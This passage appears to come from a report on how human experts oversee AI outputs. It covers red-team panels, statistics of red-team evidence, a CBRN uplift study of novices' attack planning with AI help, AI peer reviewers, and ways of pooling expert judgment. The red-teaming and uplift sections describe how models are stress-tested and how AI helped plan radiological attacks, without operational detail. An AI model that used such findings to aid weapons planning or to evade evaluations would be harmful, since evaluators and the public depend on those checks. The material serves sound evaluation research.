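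In the 2025 biosecurity study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI then matched them, yet in the later survey about the Active Site trial, the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The groups and exact questions differed, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that people may mispredict how much a result will worry them.

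The laboratory results changed the forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose estimate to trust, because in the 2022 tournament it had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-term risks. An organisation that wants to give more weight to accurate experts therefore needs their track record on questions close to its own, but nobody has such a record for rare disasters.

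## What can a red-team panel of specialists judge, and what does it miss?

AI companies have to decide whether a new model is safe to release, even though nobody has a record of forecasting rare disasters. To help them decide, many recruit a *red-team panel*, a group of people who look for or rate harmful behaviour in an AI system before the public gets access. Panels often include domain experts, since it may take a chemist to recognise that a chemistry answer is dangerous.

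### Who sits on a panel, and what do they deliver?

OpenAI chooses its outside testers to match the risks it expects, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. For GPT-4, its priorities included expertise in natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more. OpenAI also decides which version of a model the testers see. Testers can learn what the model is capable of from a version without safeguards, and what users could get out of it from the finished product.

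For each problem, the testers submit the prompt, the model's response, the type of risk, a rating such as low, medium or high, and notes explaining the rating. OpenAI then works out whether its policies cover the response and can turn the prompts into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote many variations on the testers' prompts, and OpenAI checked that the system refused or rewrote the bad ones. An expert's view of what counts as harmful can therefore shape tests after the panel has finished.

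Anyone can check what the prompt and the response were, but the risk rating is partly a forecast of misuse, which a chemist may be poorly qualified to make. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging outputs to get harder as models become more capable, because reviewers will need more knowledge.

A red team's findings can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they try, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. One of them, an outside expert in risk management, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. The task made little use of his expertise. Another interviewee described psychologists who advised on an AI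 therapist. They understood their questionnaires but not how generative AI works, and the questions often confused or annoyed users when an AI asked them.

Employers can also limit what a panel reports. In seventeen interviews, Ren and colleagues found that testing often began only after developers had built the software, when a deep flaw is expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win. The interviews show that such pressure exists, but not how common it is.

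### One failure or a failure rate?

Most red-team findings show that a failure can happen, but not how often. If a panellist gets an AI to recommend a fatal dose, that single example is what *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an "existence proof". Finding one takes domain knowledge and imagination. A company deciding whether to release the model also needs to know the failure rate, which is a statistical question.

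A healthcare workshop in August 2024 was good at the first task but unsuited to the second. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how its 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, worked in 12 groups that mixed clinicians with computer scientists. For about two hours, the groups asked four AI models realistic medical questions and looked for harmful answers. They didn't try to trick the models, because a doctor using one would normally mean well.

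The groups reported 32 prompts that led to harmful or wrong answers. In one, the user told GPT-4o to act as a knee surgeon and described a patient with knee pain that shot down the back of the leg. GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement, although the symptoms suggested a trapped nerve or another problem that the operation wouldn't fix. A computer scientist working alone could easily have missed this mistake. In another prompt, the user uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described how much straighter the spine had become.

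More of the failures came from GPT-4o than from any other model, but participants also preferred to use it. When the organisers tried the prompts again two to four months later, GPT-4o reproduced only four of 14 failures that participants had found on other models. The other models reproduced 58 of 89 failures first found on a different model. Ranking the models by raw failure count would therefore have been misleading. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how common harmful answers were, because participants recorded only failures. No group consisted only of clinicians, so the workshop also can't show how much the computer scientists added.

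A panel can estimate a failure rate only if it samples the questions it cares about and counts failures consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method of attack succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method was credited with a success if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was allowed only one response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures don't show which method was better.

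The panel's own mistakes also affect the result:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the panel is as accurate as the monitor in the earlier example, with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If a new version of the model cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the rate the panel reports will fall only from 5.9% to 5.1%, so a model that is ten times safer will look only slightly better. Someone who had measured the panel's catch rate and false alarm rate could correct for this.

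### What does it mean if a panel finds nothing?

By the rule of three, finding no failures in 100 independent cases puts the failure rate below about 3%. But red-team experts usually adjust each prompt after seeing the last response. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that an expert who tries 100 linked prompts has therefore run one trial, not 100. A second trial would need a different person, or the same procedure restarted from scratch.

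Fixed lists of prompts have a milder version of this problem, because many are variations on the same template. If *n* prompts come in families of *m*, and responses within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry roughly as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent prompts. With 520 prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about 153.

Even a single failure can be hard to interpret. Kaur compares how well two possible failure rates explain the results of 520 independent prompts. The table shows how strongly the results favor one rate over the other.

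| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |

One failure in the first row is reassuring, because a 1% failure rate should have produced about five. Neither result in the second row is strong evidence. A panellist who is alarmed by every failure and reassured by every clean record would misread both rows.

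When a skilled panel finds nothing, that can be much stronger evidence of safety than a clean list of prompts. Suppose a panel would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and would report success against 10% of safe ones. Finding nothing is then nine-to-one evidence that the model is safe. If the panel would instead report success against 85% of safe models, perhaps because its criteria are too loose, finding nothing is only 1.5-to-1 evidence. A company can find out which kind of panel it has by testing it on a model known to be dangerous. This works like a planted error, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result.

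### 527 novices and two kinds of expert

Experts can also rate what people manage to do with an AI's help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights tested whether an unreleased model helped novices plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 527 novices wrote plans but did not carry them out.

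| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with the internet only | Revised it with the AI |
| Control | Wrote a plan with the internet only | Did not take part |
| Treatment | Wrote a plan with the AI | Did not take part |

The design measures uplift in two ways. Comparing first-day plans shows whether the AI helps people write a plan, and comparing the crossover group's two versions shows whether it helps them improve one. The second comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of the four extra hours spent on the revised plans, because no group spent a second day revising without the AI.

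Two technical experts and two operational experts rated each plan, without knowing whether the AI had helped. The technical experts had advanced scientific training, specific weapons expertise or, in the two nuclear-related domains, decades of reactor experience. The operational experts knew how terrorists and criminals work, from research or from careers in the military, intelligence or police. If scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability, an extra expert rated the plan. Each plan therefore received four to six sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged.

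This rule catches large disagreements about likely events but can miss them when the event is unlikely. If two experts give 1% and 25%, their estimates differ by a factor of 25, but the gap is too small to bring in another rater. Adding a rater doesn't settle the disagreement either. If two experts say 10% and 60% and the third says 10%, the average is about 27%, an estimate none of them gave.

The paper gives inconsistent counts of its experts. It lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in total, but its conclusion gives 67. It also reports that the technical experts for the radiological and nuclear domains largely overlapped. If the 11 people listed for each were the same 11, the total would be 67, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Its group sizes also add up to 531 novices instead of 527. These discrepancies are too small to change the results, but they make it harder to tell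 how many independent opinions the results are based on.

### A test of significance and size

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a difference was statistically significant and large enough to matter. They started with a 5% significance threshold and made it stricter to account for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, 20 comparisons would produce one false alarm on average even if the AI had no effect. The increase also had to be at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on the 11-point scale or ten percentage points on a probability. The same measure had to pass both tests in both comparisons, so extra time on the second day couldn't produce a positive result by itself.

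Only the radiological domain passed. The developers then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The size requirement prevents alarm over trivial differences in a large study, but it works poorly for rare disasters. An AI that raised a plan's chance of causing mass casualties from 2% to 8% would quadruple the risk and still fall short of the requirement, because the increase is only six percentage points. An expert who considers ratios as well as differences would notice this. The ratings of individual steps might still show the improvement.

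For the plans that had the AI's help, the table also shows whether the experts judged the AI's instruction to be as good as an expert teacher's, and both panels' estimates of the chance that a plan would cause mass casualties.

| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Mass casualties, technical experts | Mass casualties, operational experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 19% |
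| Biological | No | 19% | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 21% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | Not rated | Not rated |

The AI's instruction was about equally good in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological domain showed material uplift. A panel that rated only the AI's answers would have missed this difference.

### Why two panels were better than one

A single panel would have hidden some of the disagreement between technical and operational experts. In the chemical domain, the technical experts' ratings showed no uplift, while the operational experts' ratings of revised plans came close to the threshold. For radiological plans, the technical experts gave plans that novices had written with the AI from the start a 28% chance of successful delivery, compared with 17% for revised plans. The operational experts rated the revised plans higher, at 28% compared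 with 21%.

The two panels' estimates differed most for biological plans. Both estimated the chance that the whole plan would cause mass casualties, so the gap between 2.6% and 19.6% can't simply reflect different questions. The higher estimate is about 7.5 times the lower, so at least one panel was wrong by a factor of 2.7 or more.

The way the researchers combined the two panels' figures decided one of their results. As a separate check on reliability, they compared the lower of the two panels' averages with a threshold from the historical record, 4% for biological plans. The lower average, 2.6%, was below the threshold, but the mean of the two, about 11%, would have been above it. Using the lower figure makes some sense, because a plan needs both the science and the operation to work. But if each panel assumed that the other half would go well, even the lower figure would be too high.

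### Probabilities that nobody can check

Gupta and colleagues concede that the experts' estimates of success are projections. Carrying out the plans would be unethical, so nobody can check whether the experts were right. In the laboratory trial, where estimates could be checked, the median virologist greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

Researchers can still check whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a plan has five steps and an expert gives each an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the expert's estimate for the whole plan should be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Small errors in the step estimates can change this result a lot. At 70% per step, it would roughly halve, to 17%.

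Steps in a real plan are rarely independent, since someone who manages the first is probably more capable than average. But the study's instructions avoid this problem. They told experts to rate each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and probabilities of that kind multiply whether or not the steps are independent:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

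An expert who rates five such steps at 80% each and the whole plan at 50% has therefore made a mistake, whatever the plan, because the step ratings multiply to about 33%. A whole-plan rating below 33% could be reasonable, since the technical experts' step ratings left out operational problems such as the police.

Gupta and colleagues collected the data needed to compare the whole-plan ratings with the products of the step ratings, but they don't report that comparison. It would have to be made separately for each expert and plan, because averaging first can make consistent ratings look inconsistent. For example, if every step has a 100% chance in one plan and a 0% chance in another, the average whole-plan rating should be 50%, but multiplying the average step ratings would give 3%. An expert who passed this check could still be inaccurate, since consistent ratings can all be too high.

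None of the 42 known radiological plots in the database the researchers used caused 100 or more casualties. By the rule of three, this suggests a rate below about 7%, yet both panels gave the novices' plans an average of 21%. The comparison is loose, because the study defined harm differently and its scenarios may not resemble past plots. Still, the gap is large enough to ask whether the experts started from a base rate.

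This kind of error affects the uplift result less than the probabilities themselves. If experts overrate both the plans made with the AI's help and those made without it, the comparison can still show correctly which group did better. But the size of the difference may be wrong. If experts double every probability, a true difference of six points becomes 12, which is enough to meet the size requirement. Blinding also can't remove a bias towards fluent writing, and an AI could make a plan more fluent without making it more workable.

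### What should a panel's report include?

Readers can judge a panel's ratings better if they know how much the experts agreed. Gupta and colleagues describe the experts' qualifications, the blinding and the rule for extra ratings, but give no figure for agreement between raters. Readers therefore can't tell whether the averages reflect broad consensus or opposite opinions averaged together.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for reports on tests of an AI's chemical and biological knowledge. When people grade the answers, the report should describe the graders, how the developer recruited them, whether they were blinded and how they resolved disagreements, and it should give a measure of their agreement. It should also state what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. However, STREAM covers fixed sets of test questions,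 and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies. The criteria measure how fully a developer reports a test, so a report on a badly designed test can still meet them.

Developers' reports have fallen well short of the standard even on ordinary tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. All three reports left the same seven criteria unmet, including the one about overturning evidence. The three companies were among the most open at the time, but their reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed.

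A report on a red-team panel would also need to explain what counted as one trial and how the panel performed against a model known to be dangerous. Kaur includes both in a proposed template. An outside evaluator can help if a developer would rather not publish bad news. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, has released some of its reports independently of the companies whose models it tested.

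The need for secrecy justifies withholding some findings, but not most of these details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests proposes keeping a model's specific vulnerabilities private but generally publishing the method of analysis and the study's limitations. An attacker would learn almost nothing from how often two experts disagreed.

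## Does combining different kinds of expert close the gaps?

The pharmacologist reviewing the migraine trial needs help with statistics, security and forecasting, and a drug company can usually find people with those skills. The company can combine their judgments in three ways.

| Method | Who judges what | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Split the question | Each specialist judges one part | The parts can be judged separately, and somebody puts the answers together correctly |
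| Add a second reviewer | The domain expert and another specialist both review the whole output | The second reviewer catches errors the first one misses, and somebody acts on them |
| Pool the answers | Everyone answers the same question, and a formula combines the answers | Everyone knows something relevant, and they make different errors |

### Splitting the question

The migraine trial is fairly easy to split among experts without any of them having to learn another field. The pharmacologist can judge the mechanism, a statistician the sample size, a security specialist the history of the data file, and a forecaster the chance that the effect will hold in other patients.

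Someone still has to combine the four answers. Suppose each specialist is 90% sure that their part of the analysis is sound, and that this confidence is justified. If the parts are independent, the chance that all four are sound is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Four confident approvals can therefore leave about a one-in-three chance that something is wrong, a risk that none of the specialists was asked to estimate.

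Specialists who each check one part of the question can also all miss the same error. Suppose two of the 12 patients the AI counted as improved on the drug had dropped out of the trial. The pharmacologist may think counting them is a statistical convention, while the statistician may think it is a medical judgment and accept the 12 as given. The security specialist finds nothing because nobody altered the file. Without those two patients, the drug's advantage over placebo falls from 25 percentage points to 15. To catch this, one person has to be responsible for the whole argument and ask each specialist what they assumed. That person needs to know a little about every field, so splitting the question reduces the need for broad skills but doesn't remove it.

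Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol want to split the work between radiologists and AI in a similar way. Their 2025 editorial proposes three arrangements, which the Radiological Society of North America summarises in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In the first, the AI prepares the patient's background from the medical records and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist reads the scan first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

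The main advantage of separating the roles is that radiologists would less often have to combine their own reading with the AI's, which they did badly in the chest X-ray experiment. Separating the roles doesn't teach them to do this better.

One objection is that each arrangement only changes what the radiologist has to check. If the AI leaves an earlier cancer out of the patient's background, the radiologist won't know unless they open the records. If the AI drafts the report, the radiologist has to proofread it, and doctors often miss errors in AI drafts.

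The third arrangement can hide errors completely. Suppose 500 of 10,000 X-rays show a problem, and the AI clears 6,000 X-rays as normal, including 20 of those 500. No radiologist sees the 20 unless the hospital also has some cleared X-rays checked. Even if a radiologist checks 300 of the cleared X-rays at random, there is a 36% chance that the sample includes none of the 20. The other 4,000 X-rays go to radiologists, and 12% of these show a problem, compared with 5% before. Radiologists used to the old base rate would have to adjust.

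Rajpurkar and Topol want to test their plan in pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes. They expect hospitals to mix the three arrangements. A trauma centre, for example, might let the AI go first overnight but have the radiologist go first when teaching trainees.

### Adding a statistician

Medical journals have a similar problem to the drug company's, because the clinicians who review research papers may miss statistical errors. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested two remedies at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers added a statistical reviewer for some papers, suggested that the clinical reviewers use a checklist for others, and did both for a third group, choosing the papers at random.

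Two evaluators scored 115 papers before and after review without knowing which group each paper was in. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, for a total between 36 and 180. Papers started at 84.5 on average. Those reviewed only by clinicians gained about 4.5 points, while those that also had a statistician gained 9 to 11. Adding a statistician raised scores by an estimated 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Suggesting a checklist added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), which could be chance.

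Adding a statistician most improved how papers described their quantitative methods, results and study design, as one would expect if statistical skill made the difference. But papers with a statistician also had three reviewers instead of two, so some of the gain may have come from simply having a third reviewer. The scores measured how well a paper reported its research, not whether its conclusions were right. The journal enclosed the checklist with a letter but never asked whether reviewers had used it.

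In the next trial, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues randomly assigned 92 papers to the usual review or to the usual review plus a second one, in which a senior statistician checked for items that reporting guidelines call for but the paper lacked. The extra review raised overall quality by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.54) included zero. Quality improved in 43% of the papers with the extra review and 20% of the others.

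Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers. The researchers think high methodological standards are difficult to meet so late in a study. After a trial has ended, authors can add a confidence interval but not another 100 patients. Getting an AI to redo its analysis is probably easier than getting authors to redo theirs, but the AI can't add patients either. The extra review took the statistician about 70 minutes per paper, which is a lot for an overseer with dozens of AI outputs to check.

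*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined two trials of adding a statistician and estimated the benefit at 0.58 standard deviations, with a wide interval from 0.19 to 0.98. The same team ran both trials at the same journal, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

The overseer from the first section, who catches 80% of 70 domain errors and 20% of 30 adjacent ones, shows why the choice of second reviewer matters. Suppose that a specialist in the adjacent skills catches 20% of the domain errors and 80% of the adjacent ones, and that the two reviewers' misses are independent.

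| Reviewers | Domain errors caught (of 70) | Adjacent errors caught (of 30) | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain expert | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Two domain experts | 67.2 | 10.8 | 78 |
| Domain expert and adjacent specialist | 58.8 | 25.2 | 84 |

The real advantage of the mixed pair is probably larger, because two people with the same training tend to miss the same errors. But any second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of correct outputs and one objection is enough to reject an output, the pair will reject almost 10% of the correct ones.

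### What human and AI reviewers each catch

An AI could also be the second reviewer. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and backed by enough evidence.

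For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewers. The table shows the average share of criticisms that were correct and the share that passed all three tests.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
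| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI models made more mistaken criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The comparison isn't quite even, because each AI could make at most five criticisms per paper and the humans had no limit. A reviewer limited to five will probably leave out the trivial ones.

The scientists' comments suggest that the AI models were good at what many domain experts find hard. In 45 of the 132 comments about the AI's strengths, the scientists praised its statistical and methodological rigour, and in 28 they praised it for inspecting the code. One scientist admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. Of the 260 comments about weaknesses, 54 were about the AI's ignorance of what is normal in a field. For instance, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not including enough detail to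 reproduce the analysis, but physicists at CERN normally keep that material within the collaboration. Another 37 comments were about the AI calling something missing when it was in the paper.

Pairing a domain expert with an AI therefore seems promising, since the expert can dismiss complaints that ignore the field's customs and the AI can check the statistics. However, the judges in this study were domain scientists, so they may have accepted some bad statistical criticisms and rejected some good ones. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because both rated most criticisms correct.

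Using several AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because their criticisms overlap. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI models, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. One AI raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made. Three independent AI models would together have raised 1 − 0.73³, or 61%, of those points, but the three models tested raised only 46%. Some of this overlap may come from flaws that are easy for anyone to see. All three models are about a year old, so newer ones may account for a field's customs better, but their criticisms could still overlap.

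### Weighting experts by their test results

Pooling judgments is most useful when nobody can settle a question by calculating the answer, such as how many novices will manage to grow a virus with an AI's help. It is less useful when one person has done a calculation that the others haven't. Suppose three pharmacologists are 90% sure that the migraine tablet works, and a statistician who has calculated the confidence interval is 40% sure. Their average is 77.5%, which is much closer to the pharmacologists' view. It would be better for the statistician to show them the calculation.

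The best-known way to give better forecasters more influence is Roger Cooke's *classical model*. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains it in detail. Experts answer test questions as well as the real ones. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

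These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern. With *M* test questions, the organiser calculates

2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each range and *p* is the share that should have. The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly, which the model approximates with a standard chi-square test.

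With ten questions, an expert whose four ranges contain one, four, four and one of the true answers scores 0.83, the highest score possible. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain three, two, two and three scores about 0.002. A second score, for informativeness, rewards concentrated answers over ones spread evenly across all possible values. Without it, an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges.

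An expert's weight is their calibration score *C* times their informativeness score *I*, divided by the total for all the experts:

*w*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ*I*ᵢ / Σ *C*ₖ*I*ₖ

Experts who score below a chosen cut-off on calibration get no weight. The pooled probability is the weighted average, Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is now expert *i*'s probability.

Suppose a virologist's answers imply a 40% chance that more than a fifth of novices will succeed, while a superforecaster's imply a 10% chance. Both have an informativeness score of 1.2, but the virologist's calibration score is 0.1 and the superforecaster's is 0.4. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.12 for the virologist and 0.48 for the superforecaster, so their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The pooled forecast is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%, compared with 25% if both had equal weight.

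The model is much less well tested on questions that ask directly for the probability of an event. Hanea and Nane note that a version for such questions exists but few people have used it. They also recommend test questions on the same subject and in the same format as the real ones, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Otherwise, a virologist who did well on test questions about viruses could get a large weight on a question about novices.

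### Do the weights help?

Most individual experts do badly on Cooke's test. In older studies of 322 experts, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05, a common threshold for poor calibration. Only about 7% of pooled answers in a larger set of studies scored that low, and a third of those pooled answers used equal weights. Pooling therefore helps a lot, but how much unequal weights add is less clear.

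Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well performance weights work on questions that weren't used to set them, since they are bound to look good on the test questions that were. According to Cooke's (2008) reply, Clemen believed that performance weights and equal weights did not differ significantly on new questions.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally, using 49 studies that covered 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the performance weights using about 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for different splits. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this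 lopsided would be about one in five million.

However, the combined score multiplies calibration by informativeness, and performance weights improved only informativeness. The average calibration score on the new questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weights made up for this with narrower ranges. A company that needs a precise estimate might accept the lower calibration, but an overseer who worries most about failing to anticipate a disaster might prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

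For single best estimates, most of the benefit came from pooling the experts' full ranges of answers. Averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.46 times as large as pooling their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as using performance weights. Performance weights therefore account for a further factor of only 1.13 (1.65/1.46). In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle values was 533, but the middle value of the pooled ranges was close to 200 even with equal weights.

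Cooke and colleagues also found evidence that some experts really are better than others. When they shuffled the answers randomly among the members of each panel, the differences between members were much smaller than in the real panels. This supports giving better experts more weight, but it doesn't show that an organisation can always find suitable test questions. An organisation that can't would still get much of the benefit by asking everyone for a range and pooling the ranges equally.

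### Answering, discussing and answering again

Pooling by formula alone gives experts no chance to correct misunderstandings. The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Each person first looks into the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lies within that range, and a best estimate. They then see everyone's answers and discuss the reasons for them. Each person privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

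Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of stranded turtles. They divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds of estimates, one before a group discussion and one after. The organisers adjusted the ranges so that they should contain the truth 80% of the time. The typical group's ranges did so 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards, a gain of about one question per group. Best estimates became more accurate in six groups and less accurate in two.

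Every group had a discussion, so the study can't show how much people would have improved just by thinking again. The case for using a group instead of an individual is stronger. After discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals, and the organisers couldn't have picked the best individuals in advance, because neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy.

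Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, found that adding Cooke's weights to these forecasts made the pooled ranges narrower than equal weights did, with no noticeable difference in calibration. They tested the weights on the same questions that had produced them, so even this modest gain may be overstated. They also point out that an expert whose middle value was exactly right on nine of ten questions would get a very poor calibration score, because Cooke's model would count nearly all of the true answers as falling in the same range.

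### How discussion goes wrong

A group can have all the knowledge it needs and still decide badly because its members talk mainly about what they all know already. Stasser and Titus (1985) demonstrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, the groups usually chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers gave each student only part of it, so that another candidate looked better to each of them, the groups usually chose wrongly, even though the members had all the information between them. Psychologists call this distribution of information a *hidden profile*.

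Suppose four specialists reviewing an AI's trial analysis all know the same three reasons to approve it, and each also knows one reason to reject it that the others don't. If all the reasons are equally strong, each specialist will favour approval before the discussion starts. But together they know three reasons to approve and four to reject. If they discuss only the reasons they share, they will approve the analysis unanimously, and the agreement will make them more confident. Averaging their votes would give the same wrong result.

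Discussion can also give the most senior person too much influence. Hanea and Nane warn that putting experts in one room can lead to halo effects, where people trust someone's answer because of their general reputation, and can let dominant personalities take over. Suppose a senior pharmacologist gives the migraine tablet an 80% chance of succeeding in a larger trial, and three colleagues privately give it 30%, 30% and 40%. The average is 45%. If each colleague moves halfway towards the senior pharmacologist, it rises to 62.5%. The senior pharmacologist then has as much influence as an expert with a weight of 0.625, despite not having answered any test questions.

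The IDEA protocol guards against this by keeping the final estimates private. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to choose important issues in biological engineering, the organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds and didn't ask for a consensus. This protects people who disagree with a senior colleague, but it doesn't bring out facts that nobody mentions. To bring those out, the person responsible for the whole decision could ask each specialist before the meeting to write down the strongest reason to reject the AI's output that the others are unlikely to know.

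## Can training, built-in checks or AI assistance make up for a missing skill?

A company can rarely have a statistician, a security specialist and a forecaster review every AI output. It can instead teach the domain expert the missing skill, build checks into the work, or give the expert an AI assistant.

### Short courses

Training improves forecasts modestly. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the US forecasting tournaments, gave randomly chosen volunteers a course of less than an hour that included base rates. Over four years, their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of volunteers who hadn't taken it.

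This is a good result for an hour's work, but some gaps between forecasters are much larger. For the laboratory trial with novices, the median virologist's forecast would have scored 0.17 and the median superforecaster's 0.06. An 11% improvement would have lowered the virologist's score only to 0.15. The tournament questions also resolved fairly quickly, so the result doesn't show that the course helps with five-year forecasts.

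A statistics course can achieve more if it teaches a method that gives the right answer, as one did for gynaecologists who learned to turn percentages into counts. There is less evidence that general courses about AI work. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group for comparison, so it could not show whether the course helped.

### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

A warning takes less time than a course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in an imaginary medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with advice from an AI whose errors were always in the same direction, then 25 more without advice, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

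In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest received no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but emphasising the errors did more to stop students from following wrong advice and picking up the bias. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the bias people picked up. But in the third, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

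Developers could apply the first result with very little effort. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment read that their AI had reached 96% accuracy, and they could have read in the same instructions that it was wrong in four cases out of 100. Physicians might not respond as the students did.

A warning helps people use a skill they already have. Anyone can see whether a sample contains more dark cells than light ones, so Vicente and Matute's participants only had to look for themselves. A warning would make a pharmacologist who doesn't know how to judge a sample size more suspicious of the AI's analysis, but no better at telling good analyses from bad ones. Similarly, most of the code reviewers who had missed a security flaw still missed it after a warning.

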